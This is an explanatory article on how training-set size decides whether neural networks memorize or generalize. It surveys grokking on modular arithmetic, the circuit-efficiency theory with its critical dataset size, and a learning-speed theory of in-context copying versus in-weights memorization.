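# How dataset size sets the crossover between memorizing and generalizing solutions in neural network training

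## Memorizing, generalizing and the time each takes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Usually more than one setting of the weights achieves this. A memorizing solution fits the training examples one by one, much like a lookup table, and fails on new ones. A generalizing solution implements the rule behind the data, so it also works on new examples. Both score perfectly on the training set, so distinguishing them requires testing on held-out examples.

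A memorizing solution works like a lookup table and needs a new entry for every added example, whereas a correct rule can stay the same. Several theories therefore predict a dataset size above which training produces a generalizing solution instead of a memorizing one, though they disagree about the cause.

### Addition modulo 113

Much of the evidence comes from one toy task, modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, compare it to reading a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Experiments usually divide by 113 and use inputs from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Experimenters train the network on a random fraction of these pairs and test it on the rest. The network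 receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56.

For this task, researchers know what the generalizing solution looks like. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a small trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It turns the inputs a and b into angles on a circle, at a handful of frequencies w, and combines the angles. It then scores each candidate answer c by summing terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosines all peak when c is the right answer and largely cancel otherwise. No individual training pair appears in that formula. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, say they do not understand the algorithm behind the memorizing solution, and they estimate its share of the output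 as the part the cosines do not account for.

A logit is the score a network gives to a candidate answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest logit. A training step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the update. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In full-batch training, every step uses the whole training set, so a step and an epoch are the same. The parameter norm measures the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero, which penalizes a large norm.

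### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. They named this effect grokking, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy is near perfect. They made this run extreme on purpose, switching off weight decay and raising the training budget tenfold to show how late generalization can begin. In more ordinary runs, the delay is shorter. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113, about 3,830 pairs, and their networks fitted these quickly and generalized after around 10,000 epochs. In one run that Varma and colleagues describe, training accuracy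 was perfect by step 200 and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

The most important result for dataset size comes from another table, in which the network has to predict the single shuffle equivalent to two successive shuffles of five objects. There are 120 shuffles and so 14,400 pairs. Power and colleagues measured the median number of steps until test accuracy first reached 99%. With around 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing another 1% of the table increased that number by 40–50%. If that rate holds all the way from 30% down to 25%, the number of steps grows five- to eightfold. The time needed to fit the training data changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, falling as the data shrank. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together.

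Memorization time (T_mem) is the first training step at which a run passes a stated threshold for memorization or training fit. Generalization time (T_gen) is the first step at which it passes a stated threshold for test performance, and is also called grokking time when it comes after the network has fitted the training data. The grokking delay is generalization time minus the time at which the network fitted the training data. The choice of thresholds varies. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, uses 99% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy, and finds delays from 100 steps to over 100,000. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy. They lowered the test threshold because some runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs before matching their training accuracy, and they did not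 want to count those as grokking.

T_mem has a worse ambiguity. A network that fits its training sums may be storing them, learning the rule, or doing some of each, so the time it takes to fit them doesn't cleanly measure memorization. Song and Ye avoid this problem by timing memorization on a separate dataset with equal information content but random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Their T_mem therefore measures something different from Kataria's.

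Grokking is also fragile. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a simpler task and found that the networks only memorized when weight decay was too low. More weight decay produced a delayed rise in test accuracy, still more made training and test performance improve together, and too much prevented any learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the term has no strict definition, that the effect generally weakens as datasets grow, and that it is not a practical concern in training frontier models. They see its value in testing broader theories of learning, which is a fair description of how the experiments on dataset size use it.

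### Steps, epochs and presentations per example

The same runs can obey different scaling laws depending on what the clock counts. The number of times a network has seen each training example equals the number of epochs, and

presentations per example = steps × batch size ÷ D,

where D is the dataset size, the number of distinct training examples. In full-batch training the batch size is D, and presentations equal steps. With a fixed batch size they come apart: if some event takes a number of steps proportional to D, it takes the same number of presentations per example at every dataset size.

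Whether training time is counted in steps or in presentations of each image matters for diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces, with at most 512 images in a batch. The models began to reproduce training images after about 300 steps per image in the dataset, so doubling the dataset roughly doubled the number of steps. With 512 images in each step, that comes to about 154,000 presentations of each image for any dataset larger than 512 images. Someone who counted presentations would therefore report that dataset size has no effect, and might conclude that a model memorizes a face once it has been trained on it often enough.

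Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explains the law by training with full batches on 128 to 512 faces, so that each step showed every image exactly once. The number of steps before memorization still grew in proportion to dataset size, so the number of times each image was shown grew too. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain the law. The face datasets spanned only a factor of four in size, but the same proportionality appeared with full batches on synthetic data of up to 4,096 examples.

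How grokking time scales with dataset size also depends on whether time is measured in steps, epochs or computation. Power and colleagues mostly used batches of 512, so shrinking the training set from 30% to 25% of the shuffle table also shortens an epoch by a sixth. If the delay before generalization grows fivefold in steps, it therefore grows sixfold in epochs. A full-batch step on twice the data takes about twice the computation, so a delay proportional to D in full-batch steps requires computation proportional to D².

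### The simplest crossover

Suppose memorizing takes a steps per example, or aD steps for a dataset of D examples, and generalizing takes b steps regardless of dataset size. The two times are equal when D = b/a.

Suppose memorizing takes a = 2 steps per example and generalizing takes b = 6,000 steps regardless of dataset size. The two times are equal at 3,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the network memorizes them by step 2,000, well before it could find the rule. With 5,000 examples, memorizing would take 10,000 steps, so the network finds the rule first. If every batch holds 500 examples, memorizing takes 1,000 epochs at every dataset size, and generalizing takes 3,000,000/D epochs, where D is the number of examples. The crossover is still at 3,000 examples because converting steps to epochs multiplies both times by the same factor. The comparison gives the wrong crossover only if one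 time is in steps and the other in epochs, or if the times come from runs with different batch sizes.

Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models come close to this idealized picture. They produced good new images after about 100,000 steps at every dataset size, while memorization took 300 steps per image, so the two times are equal at roughly 330 faces. In modular arithmetic, the generalization time b is not constant, because generalization takes much longer on small datasets, as Power and colleagues found. The rising memorization curve and the falling generalization curve still cross only once, but b/a no longer gives the dataset size at which they cross.

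### Two orders of events

The times needed to memorize and to generalize determine which solution the network reaches first, but not necessarily which one it ends up with. The word "crossover" is used for a change in either.

In grokking, the network memorizes first and generalizes later. This delay disappears at the dataset size where memorizing and generalizing take equally long, but networks trained on more or less data than that may still end up generalizing. The main crossover of interest in most grokking papers is a different one, the dataset size above which the network eventually generalizes and below which it keeps memorizing however long it trains.

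Many generative models instead generalize first and memorize later. Bonnaire and colleagues' model, trained on 1,024 faces, produced no copies of its training images at 190,000 steps, but nearly half its outputs were copies at 1.62 million steps. For these models, the crossover is the dataset size at which generalizing and memorizing take the same amount of training time. Above that size, someone can stop training after the model generalizes but before it starts copying, and this window widens as the dataset grows.

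Language-style models show this order too, on tasks that allow in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave a small transformer sequences of 100 items with their labels and asked for the label of one of the items shown. The network can copy the label from the sequence (in-context learning) or recall it from its weights (in-weights learning), but only copying works for new items. The number of tasks K, here the number of distinct item-label pairs used to build the sequences, corresponds to dataset size. The network learned to copy when K was well above about 10,000, but only memorized when K was well below that. With heavier weight decay on the part that does the copying, that ability later faded as the network slowly memorized the pairs. Which solution the network learns first matters more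 here than in grokking, because a network that finishes memorizing first has almost no error left to drive it to learn copying.

The task alone does not determine whether a network memorizes or generalizes first. Pearce and colleagues found a small network that began to generalize on modular addition and then switched to memorizing, and they found settings under which a network then switched back to generalizing.

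### Four thresholds

Four different dataset sizes go by names like "critical" or "threshold" in this literature.

| Threshold | The dataset size at which... | Does longer training move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency threshold (D_crit) | both solutions produce equally large logits for the same parameter norm; it decides the outcome at convergence, when further training changes little | No |
| Speed threshold (K*) | memorizing takes as long as generalizing | No |
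| Capacity threshold | the network runs out of room to store all the examples, however long it trains | No |
| Observed threshold | an experiment first saw generalization within its training budget | Yes, downwards |

An observed threshold can be well above the efficiency threshold simply because training stopped too early, as the network for addition modulo 113 shows. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues trained nearly identical transformers on this task, with full batches, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Varma and colleagues place the efficiency threshold somewhat below 1,500 training pairs, but one of their runs, on 1,532 pairs, reached perfect test accuracy only after about 18 million epochs. Nanda and colleagues stopped at 40,000 epochs, when the same run would have counted as a failure.

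The dataset size at which generalizing becomes as fast as memorizing is higher still. With 3,830 training pairs, the network still memorizes thousands of epochs before it generalizes. Nobody has located the exact threshold for this network, but for the related task of addition modulo 97, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes training on only 1,882 of the 9,409 sums as critical for producing the delay, which vanishes when the training set includes a larger fraction of the sums.

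The transformer has about 226,000 weights. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight in their own small transformers, and a random label in this task takes just under 7 bits to store. At that rate, this network could memorize roughly 26,000 labels, twice the number of possible sums in the task. If the rate is close to right for this network, no training set drawn from the task would exceed its capacity.

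Many published boundaries between memorizing and generalizing depend partly on how long the networks were trained. Kataria counts a run as non-grokking if it has not generalized within 150,000 steps, and 59 of 356 completed runs had not. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on one operation, a cubic polynomial modulo 97, never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the operation's table as training data. Neither result shows that the networks could not have generalized with more training.

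Capacity and speed are the pair most easily confused. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type language models hold about 3.6 bits per weight, and report that they memorize until they are full, "at which point 'grokking' begins". This is a capacity threshold, and "grokking" here means the start of generalization, whether or not it comes long after a perfect fit. Networks can also generalize before they run out of capacity. Some of Song and Ye's transformers had estimated capacities well above what their training sets required, yet still generalized with no delay because the rule was quicker to learn than the individual examples.

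## The efficiency theory and its critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues proposed the theory behind the efficiency threshold to explain why a network that already fits its training data would go on to replace a lookup table with a rule. They argue that training also penalizes large weights, and that on a large enough dataset a rule needs smaller weights than a lookup table.

### What training rewards after a perfect fit

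Training lowers a number called the loss, which in this theory has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × P²

Here P is the parameter norm and λ is the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy measures how far the network is from certainty about the correct answers. The softmax function turns each example's logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer) over the training set.

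Cross-entropy can keep falling after accuracy is perfect. In addition modulo 113, suppose the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 others by z. The cross-entropy is then ln(1 + 112e^(−z)), which is 0.56 for z = 5 and 0.005 for z = 10, although the network gives the same answers in both cases. More generally, Varma and colleagues prove that if a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore always pushes towards larger logits, which usually require larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

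Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a mechanism by which a network produces answers, and a network can contain more than one. Suppose a network has both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Both raise the correct logit on the training examples, so cross-entropy alone doesn't favor either. The weight norm favors the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logit from smaller weights. Shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one therefore lowers the loss without changing any training answers.

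On this account, grokking requires a task with both a memorizing and a generalizing solution, where the generalizing solution is more efficient but slower to learn. The difference in efficiency causes the network to shift from memorizing to generalizing during training. The shift is delayed because the generalizing solution takes longer to learn; otherwise, the network would generalize from the start.

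### A simulation with two circuits

Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating them in a model with only two circuits, both fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer for every input. The memorizing table does the same for training inputs, but for each test input it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The model adds them up with adjustable weights:

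logit = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

Its answer to a test input is right when w_G is larger than w_M.

To control how fast each weight grows, they made it the product of two subweights and applied gradient descent (small steps in the direction that lowers the loss) to the subweights. Each step changes a subweight in proportion to the size of its partner, so a weight with two small subweights grows slowly at first and then accelerates. In each pair, one subweight starts at 0 and the other starts at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit or 1 for the memorizing circuit. This 200-fold difference reduces both the growth of the subweight that starts at 0 and the effect of that growth on the product, so w_G initially grows 40,000 (200 × 200) times more slowly than w_M.

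This device represents a conjecture about real networks. In an interview with Filan (2024), Vikrant Varma explained that a network can store each example independently, so each memorized example helps by itself, whereas the parts of a rule are of little use until the others are in place. He also said that the theory does not explain why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly in practice.

The last part of the model is each circuit's parameter norm. A circuit with weight w has norm w^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm at weight 1. The formula comes from networks with κ layers, no constant terms, and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2, so doubling the logits takes about 1.78 times the norm. No network has 1.2 layers, so this value is a modeling choice,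 and it affects the results. They also used 113 possible answers, a weight decay of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Simulation | Norm at weight 1 (generalizing / memorizing) | Nonzero starting subweight (generalizing / memorizing) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions present | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss falls late: grokking |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss stays high |
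| Equal learning speeds | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

In the run that grokked, the generalizing weight didn't grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then took over from the memorizing weight, and the total norm fell.

The simulation supports the claim that the three conditions are sufficient, and Varma and colleagues use it only for that. They chose the efficiencies and speeds by hand, and the model does not include the number of training examples. Explaining why a rule should be more efficient than a lookup table requires a separate argument.

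### Why there should be a critical dataset size

A network trained with weight decay on D examples should be at least as efficient as one trained on the same examples plus one more. If the second network were more efficient, it would also do better on the original D examples, with a similar cross-entropy and a smaller norm, and training on those examples should already have produced it. So efficiency should stay level or fall as a dataset grows.

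Adding a training example lowers a network's efficiency if the network trained without it gets that example wrong. A generalizing network already gets the new example right, so its efficiency stays constant. A memorizing network almost always gets it wrong and needs extra norm to store it, so its efficiency falls with nearly every added example.

For the two efficiencies to cross, memorizing must also be the more efficient solution on small datasets. Varma and colleagues hypothesize that it is, because memorizing fewer than five examples, say, must be extremely easy. The two efficiencies therefore become equal at some dataset size, D_crit, provided the task has enough possible inputs. If it has only a few, memorizing the outputs for all of them may still be more efficient than learning the rule.

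As a toy example, suppose that, at some fixed logit, the generalizing solution has a norm of 30 at every dataset size, so its squared norm is 900. Suppose also that the memorizing solution stores each example in separate weights and that each example adds 1.2 to its squared norm, for a total of 1.2D with D examples. The two solutions are equally efficient at D = 900/1.2 = 750. At 300 examples, the memorizing solution has a squared norm of only 360, so it is much more efficient. At 3,000 examples, its squared norm is 3,600, four times that of the generalizing solution.

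The figure of 1.2 per example is invented, but the scale is realistic. Varma and colleagues estimated D_crit for addition modulo 113 by comparing norms in this way. Networks that only generalized usually had norms of about 27 to 33. Networks trained on random labels, which could only memorize, reached such norms at 500 to 1,000 examples. In the toy calculation, the crossing is at about 610 examples for a generalizing norm of 27 and about 910 for a norm of 33, so ordinary variation between training runs can move the threshold by hundreds of examples.

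The argument's weakest step is assuming that training finds the most efficient network available. Varma told Filan that he doubts this, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different efficiencies. Even modular addition has many generalizing solutions, since a network can use different sets of frequencies.

### Why the strength of weight decay should not move it

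In the toy network, the weight decay penalty is (λ/2) × 900 for the rule and (λ/2) × 1.2D for the lookup table. Doubling λ doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 750 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero.

Weaker weight decay lets the logits grow larger before the forces balance, and larger logits require a larger norm. D_crit stays the same only if this raises the norm of both solutions by the same factor. The simulation ensures this by using the same κ for both circuits, but real circuits might scale differently, in which case D_crit would change with λ. The prediction that D_crit does not depend on weight decay is therefore a test of the theory, and it held when Varma and colleagues retrained grokked networks on smaller datasets under different weight decays.

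Weakening weight decay should lengthen the time to grok without changing the outcome, because weight decay is what shifts norm from one circuit to the other. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a result of this form for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Their networks start with large weights, of scale α, and train with small weight decay in very small steps.

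At first the weights shrink as αe^(−λt), where t is training time, and their direction hardly changes. The network fits the training data, but only as a simple classifier on fixed features would. Around t = (1/λ) ln α, when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, the network changes abruptly and moves toward the solution with the smallest norm that still gets every training example right by a set margin. This is very nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by the most efficient solution. The definition of this solution does not involve λ, but the time before the change is proportional to 1/λ, so with the same starting weights, a tenth of the weight decay makes the wait ten times as long.

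In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir found the same two stages for a broad class of losses. When the weight decay strength λ is small, training first fits the data much as it would without weight decay. Then, at times of order 1/λ, the weights drift slowly towards a smaller norm.

Lyu and colleagues prove only that the network approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for the smallest norm, but another point may have a smaller one. A small norm also does not guarantee generalization. In one of their experiments, a network trained on 32 examples first reached 100% test accuracy and much later fell to nearly 50%, because the early classifier happened to suit the task and the later one did not. They call this "misgrokking".

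In another of their experiments, the network memorized first and then generalized, which is the usual order. Only 3 of 100,000 input features mattered, and the network had 256 training examples. Leaving aside constant factors, standard bounds put the number of examples needed at around 3 × 100,000 for the early classifier and around 3² × ln(100,000), or roughly 100, for the later one. The training set size fell between these two estimates, which suggests the order observed.

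### One circuit or a mixture

When one circuit is more efficient than another, it isn't obvious whether the best network uses only that circuit or some of both. Varma and colleagues answer this for their model in a result they label Theorem D.4. It assumes that all the circuits give identical logits on the training data, so that cross-entropy depends only on the total weight. The penalty for each circuit is proportional to w^(2/κ) × P², and the answer depends on κ:

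- If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.
- If κ is below 2, every circuit gets some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation has κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. With norms of 1 and 2, the generalizing circuit should therefore get eight times the weight of the memorizing one. Splitting a total weight of 9 in that ratio gives a penalty of 8^(5/3) + 4 × 1 = 36, compared with 9^(5/3), about 38.9, for putting it all on the generalizing circuit. If κ were 4, the penalty would grow only as the square root of the weight, and the same split would give a penalty of about 6.8, compared with 3 for the generalizing circuit alone.

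Filan compares this to investing with diminishing or increasing returns. The penalty grows as the square of the norm. It is best to spread norm over several circuits if logits grow more slowly than that, and to put it all into the best circuit if they grow faster. The theorem also covers other penalties on the weights and most ordinary training losses, including squared error.

If κ is 2 or more, all the weight switches from one circuit to the other at D_crit, whereas if κ is 1.2, the mixture changes gradually. In the toy calculation, the ratio of generalizing to memorizing weight is (D/750)^1.5, which is 1 at 750 examples, 2.8 at 1,500 and 8 at 3,000. The theory does not determine which case applies to real networks. Varma and colleagues looked for networks that settle at middling test accuracy near D_crit, as a mixture would suggest, and found some. This behavior is called semi-grokking.

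Those mixtures are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind κ, because if κ is the number of layers, any network with two or more layers should end up with a single circuit. Varma also suggested to Filan that a network with spare capacity can raise its logits with less added norm by duplicating a circuit than by scaling it up. But n copies give n times the logit for √n times the norm, which amounts to κ = 2 and again favors a single circuit. The relation between norm and logits in a trained transformer is therefore probably more complicated than a single power law.

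In the two-circuit model, every test input behaves alike, so test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as w_G exceeds w_M. A mixture of the two circuits therefore doesn't produce intermediate accuracy by itself. Varma attributed the intermediate values in real networks to the generalizing circuit being more confident on some inputs than on others. He called the model's assumption of independent circuits "completely unrealistic", since the two circuits share many of the same weights in real networks, but defended the model because it predicts well anyway.

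### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. Power and colleagues had already seen networks grok without weight decay, and with λ = 0 the loss does not penalize the norm, so the theory doesn't explain why training would favor the efficient circuit. They conclude that the theory is incomplete but not wrong. They guess that gradient descent has a similar but weaker tendency to favor generalizing circuits, known as implicit regularization, and that the speed of grokking depends on the sum of the two effects. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay weakens but still happens without it.

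Evidence from simple networks gives this guess good support. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that gradient descent on homogeneous networks approaches the same kind of large-margin solution without weight decay. In their own runs on modular addition, a two-layer network without weight decay eventually generalized perfectly, but it did so gradually and could take exponentially longer than it took to fit the training data. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks of about 12,000 weights trained on 80% of the sums in addition modulo 10. About 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, and 90% did at a weight decay of 0.1. None did at 1.0, because the penalty was too strong for the networks to learn.

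Weight decay may also help for a reason unrelated to efficiency. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes failures to grok without regularization to rounding errors. Once the network fits the training data perfectly, minimizing cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits until they are too large for the computer to calculate softmax accurately, and learning stalls. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the logits small. If that is right, a network that never groks at λ = 0 is weak evidence for the efficiency theory, since rounding errors may have caused the failure.

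In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim to have refuted the theory's account of the norm. They trained a transformer to grok addition modulo 113, then used it as a teacher for a second network learning addition modulo 107. The second network trained on the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. It generalized from 20% of the sums without weight decay, while its norm kept rising. Without the teacher, training on the same amount of data did not produce generalization within 30,000 iterations.

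This shows that the norm need not fall during grokking, but it is much weaker evidence against the efficiency theory, which compares the norms of two solutions at the same logit. Without weight decay, cross-entropy increases both the logits and the norm whichever solution the network uses. Another problem is that the teacher's probabilities carry information from a network that has already learned the rule. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the sums without a teacher or weight decay, it did not grok within 15,000 iterations.

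Singh and colleagues put the critical dataset size at about 25% of the table, or roughly 2,900 sums, because they saw no generalization at or below that size. This observed threshold differs from the efficiency threshold, D_crit, which Varma and colleagues estimate to be much lower for nearly the same task, and their run on 1,532 pairs did generalize. The teacher therefore let a network generalize from about 2,300 sums far sooner than it otherwise might have, but this does not show that the network generalized below the efficiency threshold.

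Filan proposed a more direct test, in which a network that groks without weight decay is retrained on smaller and smaller parts of its dataset. If some other form of efficiency causes the grokking, there should still be a critical size below which the network goes back to memorizing. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size may not be the right thing to vary for every kind of efficiency. He mentioned other possible kinds, including how much of the network's capacity a circuit uses and how well it withstands interference from other circuits.

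### What D_crit leaves out

The theory describes the solution that training ends up with, but explains very little about how long training takes to reach it. Varma and colleagues list the steep rise in grokking time on small datasets as an unsolved puzzle. Plausibly, the preference for the generalizing solution weakens near D_crit, where the two solutions are almost equally efficient, but they do not derive a time from this. The theory also does not predict the value of D_crit. Varma confirmed to Filan that it predicts a sharp change at some dataset size, which has to be found by experiment.

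The prediction of a critical dataset size also depends on a gap between slow, efficient circuits that generalize and fast, inefficient circuits that memorize. Modular arithmetic seems to have such a gap. Varma and colleagues expect more realistic tasks, such as language modeling, to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, in which case there may be no single dataset size at which training switches from memorizing to generalizing.

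Even for modular addition, they concede that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept". One of their networks, trained from random weights, reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked and were then trained on less data ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. On small datasets, networks that started from a generalizing solution also always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore not reached the best solution available, as the argument for D_crit requires them to do.

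## The learning-speed theory and its threshold number of tasks

The efficiency theory compares the two solutions at the end of training. Nguyen and Reddy compare how long each one takes to learn, because once the network has learned one, little error remains to drive it to learn the other. The parameter norm hardly matters in their theory, since weight decay in their standard runs was only 10^(−10).

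The theory explains a pattern that Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by mixing the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. For each number of tasks, they trained a transformer with 32 random seeds (a seed fixes the starting weights and other random choices). Near 6,000 tasks, almost every run ended either clearly memorizing or clearly generalizing. Kirsch and colleagues linked the shift from memorizing to generalizing to capacity, because memorizing gets harder for a network of fixed size as tasks are added. Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler task to test that explanation.

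### The task

Before training, they generate K items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and randomly label each item +1 or −1. Each training sequence contains N of these items with their labels, called the context, followed by a target, which is one of the N items repeated without its label. The network has to predict the missing label. N is usually 100 and refers to the number of items in the context, not the size of the dataset.

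Copying and recalling both work on every training sequence, so Nguyen and Reddy distinguish them with two kinds of test sequence. One contains only new items, which tests copying. The other uses familiar items but leaves the target out of the context, which tests memory.

The network is a single-layer transformer. Its attention layer compares the target with every item in the context and outputs a weighted mixture of the items. A feed-forward network with three ReLU layers of width 512 then turns this mixture and the target into a logit. The prediction is the logit's sign, +1 or −1.

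### Two parts that add their logits

Even this network is too tangled to solve on paper, so Nguyen and Reddy replaced it with a minimal model:

logit = (feed-forward logit for the target) + w × (attention-weighted average of the context labels)

The feed-forward part sees only the target, so all it can do is memorize. The attention part sees only how similar each context item is to the target, so all it can do is copy. It gives each item a weight proportional to e^(β × similarity), where the similarity is about 1 for the target's copy and about 0 for every other item. The copy therefore gets this share of the attention:

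e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items, the share is 1% at β = 0, 50% at β = 4.6 and 99.6% at β = 10. So β sets how sharply the network picks out the matching item, and w sets how much that item's label counts. In-context learning requires both to be large.

The model assumes that memorizing and copying happen in separate parts whose logits add together, and that two numbers, β and w, capture nearly everything about how copying develops. Nguyen and Reddy didn't derive either assumption from the transformer. They justified the model by showing that, when trained, it reproduces the transformer's sharp threshold, the sudden onset of copying, and the later fading of copying. They then tested the model's predictions on the transformer.

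### How long copying takes to learn

At the start of training, w and β are close to zero, and gradient descent changes them as follows:

dw/dt = (c1/N)(e^β − c2·w)

dβ/dt = (c1/N)·w·e^β

Here t is training time, which is proportional to the number of steps. The factor c1 is the probability that the feed-forward part assigns to the wrong label, averaged over the K items. It starts at 1/2, when that part's predictions are at chance, and falls towards 0 as that part memorizes. The factor c2 also depends on the feed-forward part and rises from 1/2 towards 1, but it matters much less.

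Both equations contain 1/N because attention is at first spread evenly over the context, so the right label makes up only a hundredth of what the attention part passes on. They contain c1 because the cross-entropy gradient on a logit is proportional to the probability given to the wrong answer. Once the feed-forward part gives 99% to the right label, c1 is 0.01 and the attention part learns at a fiftieth of its original speed. This slowdown is the only way the two parts compete before copying appears. The attention part hardly affects the feed-forward part, which memorizes as if it were alone, because attention at first changes the loss only by an amount of order 1/N.

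The time needed to learn copying follows in three steps, taking w = 0 and β = β0 at the start:

1. Drop the term c2·w, which is small early on. (With β0 near 0 and c2 at 1/2, it stays below a third of e^β.) Dividing the first equation by the second then gives dw/dβ = 1/w, so w = √(2(β − β0)).
2. Put this into the second equation, which becomes dβ/dt = (c1/N)·√(2(β − β0))·e^β.
3. Integrate from β0 up to infinity, which gives N√(2π)e^(−β0) = 2∫c1 dt.

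If every sequence contains new items, the network can't memorize anything and c1 stays at 1/2. The right-hand side is then just t, and the generalization time is

T_gen ≈ N√(2π)e^(−β0).

For N = 100 and β0 = 0, this is about 251 units of time, where a unit is some fixed number of steps that the theory doesn't determine. Twice as many items in the context take twice as long. The starting value β0 has an exponential effect: at −0.5 instead of 0, the wait is 65% longer. (The formula holds when β0 is close to zero. For large negative values, the time grows as N·e^(−2β0), which is steeper still.)

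The equations also explain why copying seems to appear suddenly. With c1 constant, β rises by only 1 in the first 84% of the wait, which increases the copy's share of attention from 1% to just 2.7%. After that, e^β makes both w and β grow faster and faster, and accuracy on new items jumps.

### How long memorizing takes, and where the two times cross

With a finite number of pairs, c1 falls during training and the attention part learns more and more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy keep track of this with

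I_K(t) = 2∫c1 dt, taken from 0 to t.

This works like a clock for the attention part. It runs at normal speed while the feed-forward part is guessing, and slows down as that part memorizes. Copying appears when the clock reaches T_gen. If the feed-forward part memorizes all K pairs, the clock may stop for good at some final reading, I_K(∞), which they interpret as the time taken to memorize. So the network learns to copy only if

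T_gen < I_K(∞).

T_gen doesn't depend on K, but I_K(∞) grows with it. Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that predicts how fast, so they measured it. They trained the feed-forward network by itself to memorize between 500 and 50,000 pairs and summed c1 over training. They found that I_K(∞) grows as K^0.7, so memorizing ten times as many pairs takes about five times as long.

An exponent below one means that larger datasets need less training per pair. The batch size was fixed, so with ten times as many pairs, each pair appeared about half as many times before the network memorized it. In the diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues, memorization time was instead proportional to dataset size, so the exponent evidently depends on the network and the task.

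Setting the two times equal gives the speed threshold:

K* ∝ (N·e^(−β0))^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43 · e^(−1.43·β0)

Doubling the context therefore raises K* by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. The observed threshold for 100 context items is about 10,000 pairs, so the theory predicts about 27,000 pairs for 200 items. Longer contexts favor memorizing because they make copying slower to learn without making the K labels harder to store.

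### Telling a speed threshold from a capacity threshold

In this model, a network that can't memorize every pair is certain to learn copying eventually. Suppose the feed-forward part can store only 90% of the pairs and has to guess the rest. Then c1 never falls below 0.05, so the clock always runs at a tenth of its normal speed or faster, and copying takes at most ten times as long to appear as it would with nothing to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy call a network capacity-constrained if I_K(t) grows without limit, as it does here. If I_K(∞) is finite, the network can store every pair, and whether copying appears depends on learning speed.

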